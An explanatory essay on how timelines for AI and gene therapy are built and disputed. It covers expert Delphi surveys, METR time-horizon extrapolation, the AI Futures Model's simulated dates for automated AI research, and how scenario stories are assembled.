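# Long-range timelines for AI and biotechnology, and why forecasts of adoption are contested

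## What a technology timeline claims

A technology timeline is a list or story of future events with dates. "Gene therapy in common use by 2040" is a typical entry. Governments consult timelines when they decide which research to support, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use them to argue about how soon machines could do most human work. Some timelines come from expert panels that answer questionnaires, and others are lists that futurists compile. Others are single detailed stories, such as "A History of the Future" and "AI 2027", or sets of alternative scenarios with none picked as the forecast.

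A milestone is a future event described precisely enough that one could later say whether and when it happened. "Gene therapy in common use" is too vague to qualify, because it has at least four readings. It could mean that gene therapy works, which was already true in the 2010s. It could mean that doctors are allowed to prescribe it, which is also already true for some diseases. *遺伝子治療（in vivo 遺伝子治療/ex vivo 遺伝子治療）*, a review of the field by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), reports that a series of highly effective treatments reached the market in the second half of the 2010s. The entry could also mean that most people who would benefit receive the treatment, or that public health has visibly improved as a result. The first two readings describe something that already exists, while the last two could still be false in 2060.

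### Capability, availability, adoption, effect

These readings correspond to four stages in the life of a technology. The table follows two technologies through them.

| Stage | Meaning | AI that does research | Gene therapy for one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | It works somewhere | An unreleased system inside one company plans and completes a research project | The treatment corrects the disease in a few trial patients |
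| Availability | People may obtain it | The company sells access to the system | A regulator approves the treatment and hospitals offer it |
| Adoption | People use it | Most laboratories run such systems as part of their ordinary work | Most eligible patients receive the treatment |
| Effect | Its use shows in health, output or employment | Laboratories produce more per researcher, or hire fewer people | Deaths from the disease fall |

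A technology can be at several stages at once, depending on how broadly we define it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Harbingers of Things to Come in Gene Therapy* links to two news items from October 2026 that illustrate this. In one, researchers announced that they had given a patient a virus designed by AI, which they described as a first. This is weak evidence of capability, since giving a patient a virus doesn't show that it cures them. The other item describes gene therapy as part of current clinical care, but adds that only a fraction of the more than 6,000 rare genetic disorders have treatable targets. So gene therapy is available for some diseases but does not yet exist for most. Even where a treatment is available, its price can limit adoption. JST puts the cost of treatment at tens to hundreds of millions of yen, and warns that health insurance systems may struggle to cover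 it as the treatments extend to more diseases.

Published timelines often mix the stages. The *2040-2049* page of Future Timeline, a website of dated predictions, lists these developments for 2040: breakthroughs in making carbon nanotubes (capability), fusion power close to commercial availability, the average person using at least one biotechnological implant (adoption), and a life expectancy of 70 for people with cystic fibrosis (effect). The implant prediction requires billions of people to agree to use one, whereas a breakthrough requires only one successful laboratory.

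Stories can combine the stages in a sentence or two. In a speculative history for *Scientific American*, the geneticist Ricki Lewis has gene therapies moving from rare disorders to common conditions such as diabetes by midcentury. By 2060 in her account, genetic prediction and treatment have become extremely precise, and health care costs have plunged. Whether the first change, a capability, would lead to the second, an effect, depends on how many people took the treatments and what each one cost. A cheap cure that few people take would leave national spending about where it was. Vague wording causes a related problem. *Next-generation editors and delivery*, part of a survey of emerging science by the Geneva foundation GESDA, describes many forms of gene editing as "mainstream" at its 25-year horizon. That sounds like adoption, but without a specified population and share, two readers in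 2050 could look at the same hospital records and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

Some timelines give separate dates for a technology's development and its use. *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019) reports on a survey in which Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) asked experts for two dates per topic. "Technical realisation" is when the technology reaches its intended performance anywhere in the world, for instance when a laboratory can see how to build a working version. "Social realisation" is when people in Japan can use it as a product or service or, for some topics, when its use has spread. The second date is therefore a forecast of adoption only for some topics. The interval between the dates also reflects both the step from laboratory to market and the change in scope from the whole world to Japan.

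A table from AMED, Japan's medical research funding agency, gives 2035 for the technical realisation of cell or gene therapies for disorders of the central nervous system, such as Parkinson's disease and spinal cord injury, and 2039 for their social realisation. An earlier AMED table gave 2029 and 2032 for the same topic, so the technical date is now six years later and the social date seven. If a timeline gave only one date for "gene therapy for Parkinson's disease", a reader could not see the interval between technical and social realisation, or tell whether a later revision reflected problems in the laboratory or outside it.

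*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, divides AI timelines into three stages. "Capability existence" begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is reached when widely used products or workflows include that ability but broad social effects have not yet appeared. "Societal transformation onset" begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. The middle stage combines availability and adoption. For software this often matters little, since a company can release a product worldwide in a day, although Sarma and colleagues note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep a system inside its developer for some time. In medicine,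 regulatory approval and patient uptake can be years apart, so a single stage for both would hide much of the uncertainty in the dates.

Sarma and colleagues illustrate the confusion with two forecasters. A computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. An economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, though they seem to disagree, because the computer scientist is dating a capability and the economist an effect. But anyone who accepts both dates must also accept that some fifteen years can pass between the existence of such systems and a major change in employment, and that claim needs its own support. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by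 two to four decades. They also give reasons why AI might move faster, including that capable systems could help with their own deployment.

A large gap between dates can come from the wording of survey questions as well as from the stages. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain the later date in one place by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but elsewhere they list the same 69-year difference among framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by the wording of a question. The second explanation deserves at least some weight, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task better than a person could in principle do every job. The 69 years should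 therefore not be read as a measured delay between invention and use.

Which stage matters depends on how the date will be used. A dangerous ability can cause harm while only a few people have it, so Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to capability. They suggest that labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust.

### Forecast, projection, scenario, conditional forecast

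Two timelines can give the same date for the same stage and still make different claims, because one author may be more committed to the date than the other. Suppose the milestone is "more than half of eligible patients in Europe receive gene therapy for disease X by 2040". The figures in this example are invented.

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as "There is a 28 percent chance of this." A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, whether or not they are likely to. For example, if doctors treat 1,000 patients in 2026 and the annual number doubles every two years, they will treat 128,000 in 2040, after seven doublings. A scenario is a description of events that could happen, with or without a probability. For example, a cheaper way of delivering genes appears in 2031, insurers agree to pay for it, and the treatment is routine by 2040.

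A conditional forecast gives a probability or date on the supposition that some other event occurs: "If the price falls below €100,000 by 2032, the chance is 70 percent." To get from there to an ordinary forecast one needs two more numbers, the chance that the price falls and the chance of the milestone if it does not. With 30 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second, the overall chance is

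0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.28.

A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance if some condition is met may hold the same beliefs as one who gives a 28 percent chance overall. A newspaper that quotes the 70 percent without the condition is then reporting a probability more than twice as high as the forecaster's overall estimate.

Climate science distinguishes forecasts from projections for practical reasons. The California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, which draws on definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions. The IPCC (2014) describes its baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, as "not intended to be predictions of the future".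 They are used for comparison with scenarios in which governments do act. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* also describes five families of socio-economic scenarios, which researchers can use as background for their climate projections without first deciding which will come true.

Writers on technology use these terms less consistently. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used "forecasting" for mapping possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one, which is nearly the reverse of the climate usage. The grammar of a timeline entry doesn't show which is meant either. Future Timeline describes 2040 in the present tense and gives no probabilities, so a reader has to ask whether the author expects an event or only thinks it possible.

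Forecasts, projections and scenarios have to be judged differently. Events can count for or against a forecast. If the price of the treatment never falls, the conditional forecast above remains untested, and the projection fails only if its arithmetic is wrong or someone presents its assumptions as fact. Critics can call a scenario incoherent or far-fetched, but they can't refute it by showing that its events never happened, because its author said only that they could. Scenarios are therefore hard to score, but they can still be useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. Their review also recommends asking more conditional questions, because an official who is given only a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change it.

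### Median date, most likely date and quartile range

Even a proper forecast loses information when its author reduces it to one year. The table below shows how a forecaster might spread probability over the possible dates of a milestone.

| When it happens | Probability | Probability that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 20% | 30% |
| 2032 | 12% | 42% |
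| 2033 | 10% | 52% |
| 2034 | 8% | 60% |
| 2035 | 6% | 66% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% (3% a year) | 81% |
| 2041–2060 | 9% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely date is 2031, since no other single year has as high a probability. The median is 2033, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ because the event can be decades late but cannot happen in the past, which skews the distribution. Technology forecasts often have this shape because there are many ways for a project to be delayed and few for it to finish much ahead of schedule. In this example, a forecaster who publishes "2031" as the most likely year thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the event will not have happened by then.

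The probability passes 25 percent during 2031 and reaches 75 percent at the end of 2038, so the middle half of this forecaster's probability lies between 2031 and 2038. When many people answer the same question, the quartile range is the span between the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of their answers. This range measures how much the people disagree, not how unsure each of them is. If twenty experts all give 2033 as their median date, the quartile range of their answers has zero width, even if every expert's distribution has the long tail shown in the table.

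The last row of the table is easy to leave out when a forecast is published. One topic in the NISTEP survey is a technique for predicting the place, size and timing, within thirty years, of inland earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Its date of technical realisation is 2037, but 28 percent of respondents chose "will not be realised" and another 28 percent chose "don't know", so at most 44 percent gave any date. A timeline entry reading "2037: earthquake prediction" would look as firm as the other entries.

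A topic's absence from a timeline is not a forecast that nothing will happen. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the Japanese surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in the 1992 round, none among the 832 topics in the 2010 round, and 44 in the 2025 round.

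## How a single milestone gets its date

Forecasters usually date a milestone by asking experts, extending a trend, or building a model of how the event would come about and running it many times. All three methods depend on human judgment. Experts use it in their answers, and forecasters use it in wording the questions. Extending a trend requires choosing the trend and the level that counts as success. A simulation requires many such choices, some of which affect the resulting date only indirectly.

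### Expert panels

The best-known way to ask experts about the future is the Delphi method, which Gordon and Helmer used at RAND in 1964 and NISTEP still uses in Japan. Panellists answer a questionnaire separately, read a summary of the panel's answers, and answer again. Gordon and Helmer preferred this to a meeting because it weakens psychological influences such as "specious persuasion". They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked at RAND or consulted for it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people per panel returned each questionnaire, so a quarter of a panel's respondents was three or four people.

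In the first round, members of the science panel proposed inventions that they thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to a list of 49 items. In the second round, each panellist divided the probability of each item among several time periods. Gordon and Helmer used these probabilities to estimate the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance, then published the median of those years as the item's date, along with the quartiles.

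One of the 49 items concerned chemical control over heredity. It went back to the panel twice, with new wording each time.

| Round | What the panel dated | Median | Quartile range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| 3 | Chemical control over hereditary defects through molecular engineering | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| 4 | Feasibility, whether or not people accept it, of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

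Most of the narrowing in the range came with the first change of wording, so it may not show that the experts were converging on an answer. "Control over heredity" could mean anything from curing one disease to choosing a child's height, and people who imagine different things will give different dates. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the range. They were less sure that it explained the later median, and noted that the panel's membership had also changed between rounds.

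The last round gives some reason to suspect conformity. Panellists read in the questionnaire that the majority expected the milestone by 2000, while a minority expected it later or never. The minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo while it was out of reach, so someone would first have to develop gestation outside the womb. Despite this argument, the upper quartile moved five years earlier, towards the majority. The new wording may explain the shift, since it covered only "some hereditary defects". The procedure may also explain it, because Gordon and Helmer asked for reasons only from people who disagreed with the majority, so panellists who moved into the majority's range no longer had to explain their answers.

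Ten years later RAND published a severe review of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that they often produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also found considerable evidence that experts and lay people gave indistinguishable answers in many cases, which makes it harder to attribute agreement to expertise. He conceded that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable, but objected that hardly anyone had checked them against independent outcomes. He wanted governments and companies to stop using the method until someone did.

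The published figures for the gene item alone cannot show whether the answers reflect knowledge or conformity. An experiment could test this by giving one panel a true summary of its answers and another panel a summary with the median moved by twenty years. If the second panel drifted towards the false median, its members were following the group.

Agreement can also reflect real information. The 1964 space panel gave very similar dates for events in the following fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable, which the experts knew and which had no equivalent for correcting genes.

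Another item shows how much wording can change a date. The panel's median date for "personality control drugs" was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. By then the item described widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to change particular personality traits. On paper this is a harder milestone than the original because it requires adoption as well as capability, but its date was 67 years earlier. The most likely explanation is that the first wording had made people think of something far more drastic.

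Surveying each person only once avoids group pressure but not the effects of wording. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues produced the two medians quoted in the previous section, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) points out a second wording effect in the same survey. Some questions gave a year and asked for the probability that the milestone would have happened by then, while others gave a probability and asked for the year.

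For someone with a settled view, these questions are equivalent, because both ask for a point on the same curve of cumulative probability. Suppose a researcher answers the first question with a 20 percent chance by 2045, but answers the second by naming 2045 as the 50 percent year (the numbers are invented). At least one of those answers must misreport what the researcher believes. In the actual survey, the two forms produced very different results, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the question. If so, the median summarises dates that many respondents worked out on the spot.

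The date also depends on which experts are asked. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues compared the survey with an aggregate of two forecasting platforms that put even odds on AGI by 2030, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, but the survey answers are also three years old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that progress was faster than AI experts had expected. The 2023 medians are therefore a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer now.

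### Trend extrapolation

An extrapolation replaces the panel with a measured quantity and assumes that it will go on growing as before. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ current level)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Going from 10 to 80, for instance, takes three.

For AI, the most influential trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives a system many software tasks that people have also done, and records how long each task took the people. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for the system. The system's "50 percent time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

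*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon in late 2025 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. To reach a working month of 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 33.4, or about 5.1 doublings. If it doubles every seven months, that would take 35 months, until around November 2028. If it doubles every four months, it would take 20 months, until about August 2027.

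Both doubling times have some support in the data. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Seven months therefore roughly matches the long-run trend, and four months the recent one. Kokotajlo had a reason to favour a return to the slower rate. Companies began to expand reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, very quickly in 2024, and they could not keep up that pace once it used most of their training budget. Fitting the trend line more carefully cannot settle this argument, because it is about causes.

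On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. METR then measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after its predecessor. Taken literally, the results for the two models imply a doubling every two months. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the others. Cotra adds that the times humans need for the long tasks were more often guessed than measured.

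That uncertainty makes the date uncertain too. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from 12 hours to a working month would take 3.8 doublings, or 15 months. It would take 20 months from 5.3 hours and five months from 66 hours.

METR has since added tasks to its test, including some that are more open-ended and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest version of METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and wrote that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

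The table shows how several possible errors would change the original calculation.

| Assumption | Doublings | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 hours to a working month | 5.1 | 35 months | 20 months |
| The true starting level is lower by a factor of 2.3 | 1.2 more | 8 months later | 5 months later |
| The target is a working year | 3.6 more | 25 months later | 14 months later |
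| Horizons on real work are shorter by a factor of 33 | 5.0 more | 35 months later | 20 months later |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. People differ in how fast they work, so the measured human times may all be too long or too short. An error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by that factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

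Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the extrapolation requires. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted across the whole record combines these easier doublings with harder ones.

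The choice of target is harder to defend than the starting value. A milestone such as "a 50 percent horizon of one month on METR's tasks" can go directly into the formula. For "AI can do a programmer's job", someone first has to decide what horizon the job requires. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80 percent reliability would be enough or whether it might take a horizon of a hundred years. Moving the target from one month to a hundred years makes it 1,200 times longer, which adds about ten doublings, or between three and six years, to the forecast.

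METR's tasks also have answers that someone can check, whereas much research does not. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work by comparing the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work with METR-style horizons for models of the same ability. At 80 percent reliability, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style figures by converting scores from another index, so some of the gap may be an artefact. Even a much smaller gap would delay the date for real work by many months, and if internal horizons also grow more slowly, as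 Naam argues, adding a fixed delay would not be enough to correct the forecast.

The same arithmetic works for revenue. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They give this extrapolation some weight, but point out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The formula has no term for levelling off, so a forecaster who expects it has to add it separately.

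### Simulation models

Simulation models let the rate of progress change over time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" story, released one such model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. In it, the rate changes mainly because AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues divide this process into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess about the task length such a system would need. It then adjusts the trend for shortages of chips, money, energy or skilled people, which would slow it, and for help from AI, which would speed it up. Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect each doubling to come more easily than the last, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite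 horizon.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes the company's human researchers unnecessary. How long the stage lasts depends on how good the automated coder's research taste already is, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress. A shortage would limit the benefit of faster programming because programs would have to wait to run.

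The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, while new ideas become harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With the median parameter values, the first effect is weaker, and each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster.

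These percentages come from repeated runs of a model. For each uncertain parameter, a forecaster specifies a range of values and their probabilities. A computer draws one value for every parameter, calculates the resulting history, notes when each milestone occurs, and repeats the process with new values. If half of the runs contain an automated coder by 2031, 2031 is the median date. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The spread of results also can't reflect anything the model leaves out, so Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, moved his median for the automated coder by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data.

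The group has revised its dates repeatedly. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model published with "AI 2027" in April 2025. With Lifland's median values and accelerating growth in both models, the date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps research before the milestone. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of improving software, and it also contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did treating computing power for experiments as a limit. Changed parameter values added the last year, including 0.6 years for slower progress than expected on METR's tasks at 80 percent reliability. Most of the revision therefore came from fixing the model. Lifland had partly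 anticipated it, since his own median was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount to mid-2030. New measurements played a larger part this time. METR had revised its test, which made the trend steeper, and the newest models continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment about what the milestone requires, which horizon measurements can't determine. In a plain extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

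In August, the group then added two other ways of dating the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A much larger change came less than three months later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

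Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at that one company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), over 11 weeks METR's team reviewed performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

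Lifland and colleagues convert this into an acceleration of about 1.7-fold due to AI, since 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2 to the power 0.8. Even in the most aggressive version of their August forecast, they had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

In response, they made simple extrapolations of recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. They also kept the existing model but discarded every run that did not match the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later because this implied slower growth between May and November.

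Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but here it leaves only runs from the edge of the old forecast, which combine values the forecasters had considered very unlikely. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, the surviving runs are wrong too and pass through the right point in November 2026 only by chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods agree on 2027 or 2028, which adds some support, but several of them rely on the same company's recent record.

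The 1.7 figure is uncertain. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. At 1.4-fold, AI's contribution would be about 1.3-fold if its share stayed at 80 percent. Outsiders can't easily choose between these numbers because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

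In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. One of his objections is to METR's account of the acceleration, which ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver. If he is right, less of the acceleration comes from AI, and the feedback that produces the early dates is weaker.

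His other objection applies even if METR's numbers are correct. They concern AI that automates AI research, and they don't show how long such a system would take to surpass experts in every other field. People who expect that to take a long time usually point to the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research, which METR did not study. The November evidence therefore supports an earlier date for the superhuman AI researcher much more directly than it supports the 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything before 2028.

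## How separate dates become one story

To turn a list of separately dated milestones into a story, a forecaster has to decide which milestones lead to which, and each link adds an assumption that the separate dates did not need. Such stories usually take the form of scenarios. Galison, in *The Future of Scenarios*, traces the scenario to Cold War military planners, who wrote quasi-fictional episodes to explore how a nuclear war might begin and escalate, or how someone might stop it. Congress later required scenarios of how people might accidentally break into a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, up to 10,000 years in the future.

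### Writing the story

Scenario writers begin by choosing drivers, the few causes they expect to shape everything else. They order the milestones so that each comes after whatever it depends on, write out the events year by year, and check that the years are consistent with each other. Some also branch the story where a different turn of events would change the outcome in an important way.

The blogger L Rudolf L published "A History of the Future, 2025–2040" in three parts in early 2025. It is a "deliberately extremely specific" guess at how things might go if current trends in AI continue. L Rudolf L does not set out a formal method, but two factors explain most of the order of events.

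One driver is a rule about which work AI masters first. AI becomes far better than people at work where a computer can check answers quickly and there is a lot of room to improve, such as programming and mathematics. It is still at roughly human level around 2030 on long tasks with no clear measure of success, such as running a company. The other driver is the physical world. Robots need training data from real homes and factories, as well as metals, energy, land and permits, all of which take time to get however good the software is.

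| Date in the story | Milestone | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | AI writes most software | Training on tasks with checkable answers |
| 2028 | AI surpasses people at programming, mathematics and AI research | An AI researcher built in 2027, and costly experiments |
| 2029 | OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots | Training data from real homes and factories |
| 2033 | Manufacturers ship 40 million humanoid robots | Factories in which robots build robots |
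| Late 2030s | Medicine can cure every disease | Clinical trials and their regulation |
| 2040 | Manufacturing output exceeds 1,000 times its 2025 level | Robot production that feeds on itself |

The story's biotechnology dates depend almost entirely on the pace of clinical trials. By about 2030, AI designs promising drugs quickly and cheaply, but the cures arrive only in the late 2030s because trials were already the slower part of the process. Americans then reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year every year. The story thus moves from a capability (cures) to an effect (a whole nation living longer), but L Rudolf L gives no date for the adoption in between, when most Americans would have to receive the treatments.

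The figures in a year-by-year story should agree with each other. L Rudolf L measures robots by how many human workers they could replace. In the story, manufacturers ship the equivalent of 80 million workers in 2033, 240 million in 2034 and apparently 1.1 billion in 2035, a total of about 1.4 billion. A later passage puts the total for 2035 at about 1 billion. Rounding or a count taken partway through the year could explain the difference, and nothing else in the story depends on it.

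Oesterle's list of dated predictions in *Living with Artificial Intelligence* contains a more serious inconsistency. He writes that superintelligence has replaced lawyers, professors and many other professionals by 2035, but dates the arrival of superintelligence to 2040. (He acknowledges that his milestones are not free of contradictions.) This can be fixed in two ways, which lead to different timelines. The job losses could be moved past 2040, or they could be attributed to weaker AI, which would then have to be good enough to do a professor's job.

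L Rudolf L follows a single course of events, and so does Oesterle until 2055, when his timeline splits and humanity ends up in paradise, in hell or extinct.

### The dispute over the robot economy

One reader objected that AI progress in "A History of the Future" seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that AI research in the scenario continues at unprecedented speed, though some of it has to wait for expensive experiments. A lack of intelligence no longer holds up much else in the economy, so people hardly notice that AI is still improving.

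Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Model, agreed that there would be bottlenecks but expected them to matter much less. He thought it would take "a year or two" to get a robot economy that grows as fast as grass, and he read L Rudolf L as expecting that economy to double about once a year for decades. He said he was very uncertain.

In the story, self-reproducing factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. Kokotajlo checked this date with a rough calculation. If the first factories cover one square mile of the planet's 55 million, they will cover most of it after 25 doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes 25 years, so he found 2055 reasonable for technology slightly better than today's. But grass and algae can double in a week or less, and at one doubling a week the same growth would take less than six months.

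Kokotajlo supported the yearly figure by pointing out that a Tesla factory of the 2020s took about a year to build and produce its own weight in material. This comparison overstates how fast a factory can copy itself, because a plant that has made its own weight in cars has not made a second plant. The factory also depends on mines, chip factories and power stations, which would have to double as well. Grass shows that physics permits much faster copying, but not how long it would take to design a machine that can do it. Kokotajlo thought the crux was whether AI progress peters out near human level or continues until AI can invent vastly better industrial technology.

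L Rudolf L's own figures also grow faster than Kokotajlo's summary suggests. The robot workforce rises from the equivalent of 1 billion people in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling every five months, although L Rudolf L cautions that the count means less as robots take on new kinds of work. The dispute affects the biotechnology dates less than the industrial ones, because faster factories could build laboratories sooner but could not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

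### Several stories instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a more formal procedure to build its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers collected 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI, kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

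One parameter they dropped was whether more than a billion people use AI every week. They classed it as "downstream", a consequence of what AI can do, how the developers compete and whether the systems are safe enough to sell. This keeps the list short, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how closely adoption follows capability.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers cut these down by excluding pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China in a world where AI cannot automate AI research. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It is open to challenge, because governments can race towards a capability they only expect.

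The researchers grouped what was left into about ten stories, drafted them year by year and sent them to 20 outside experts. The feedback changed some of the plots. The first draft of the arms race story ended in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also possible, so the final version has both endings.

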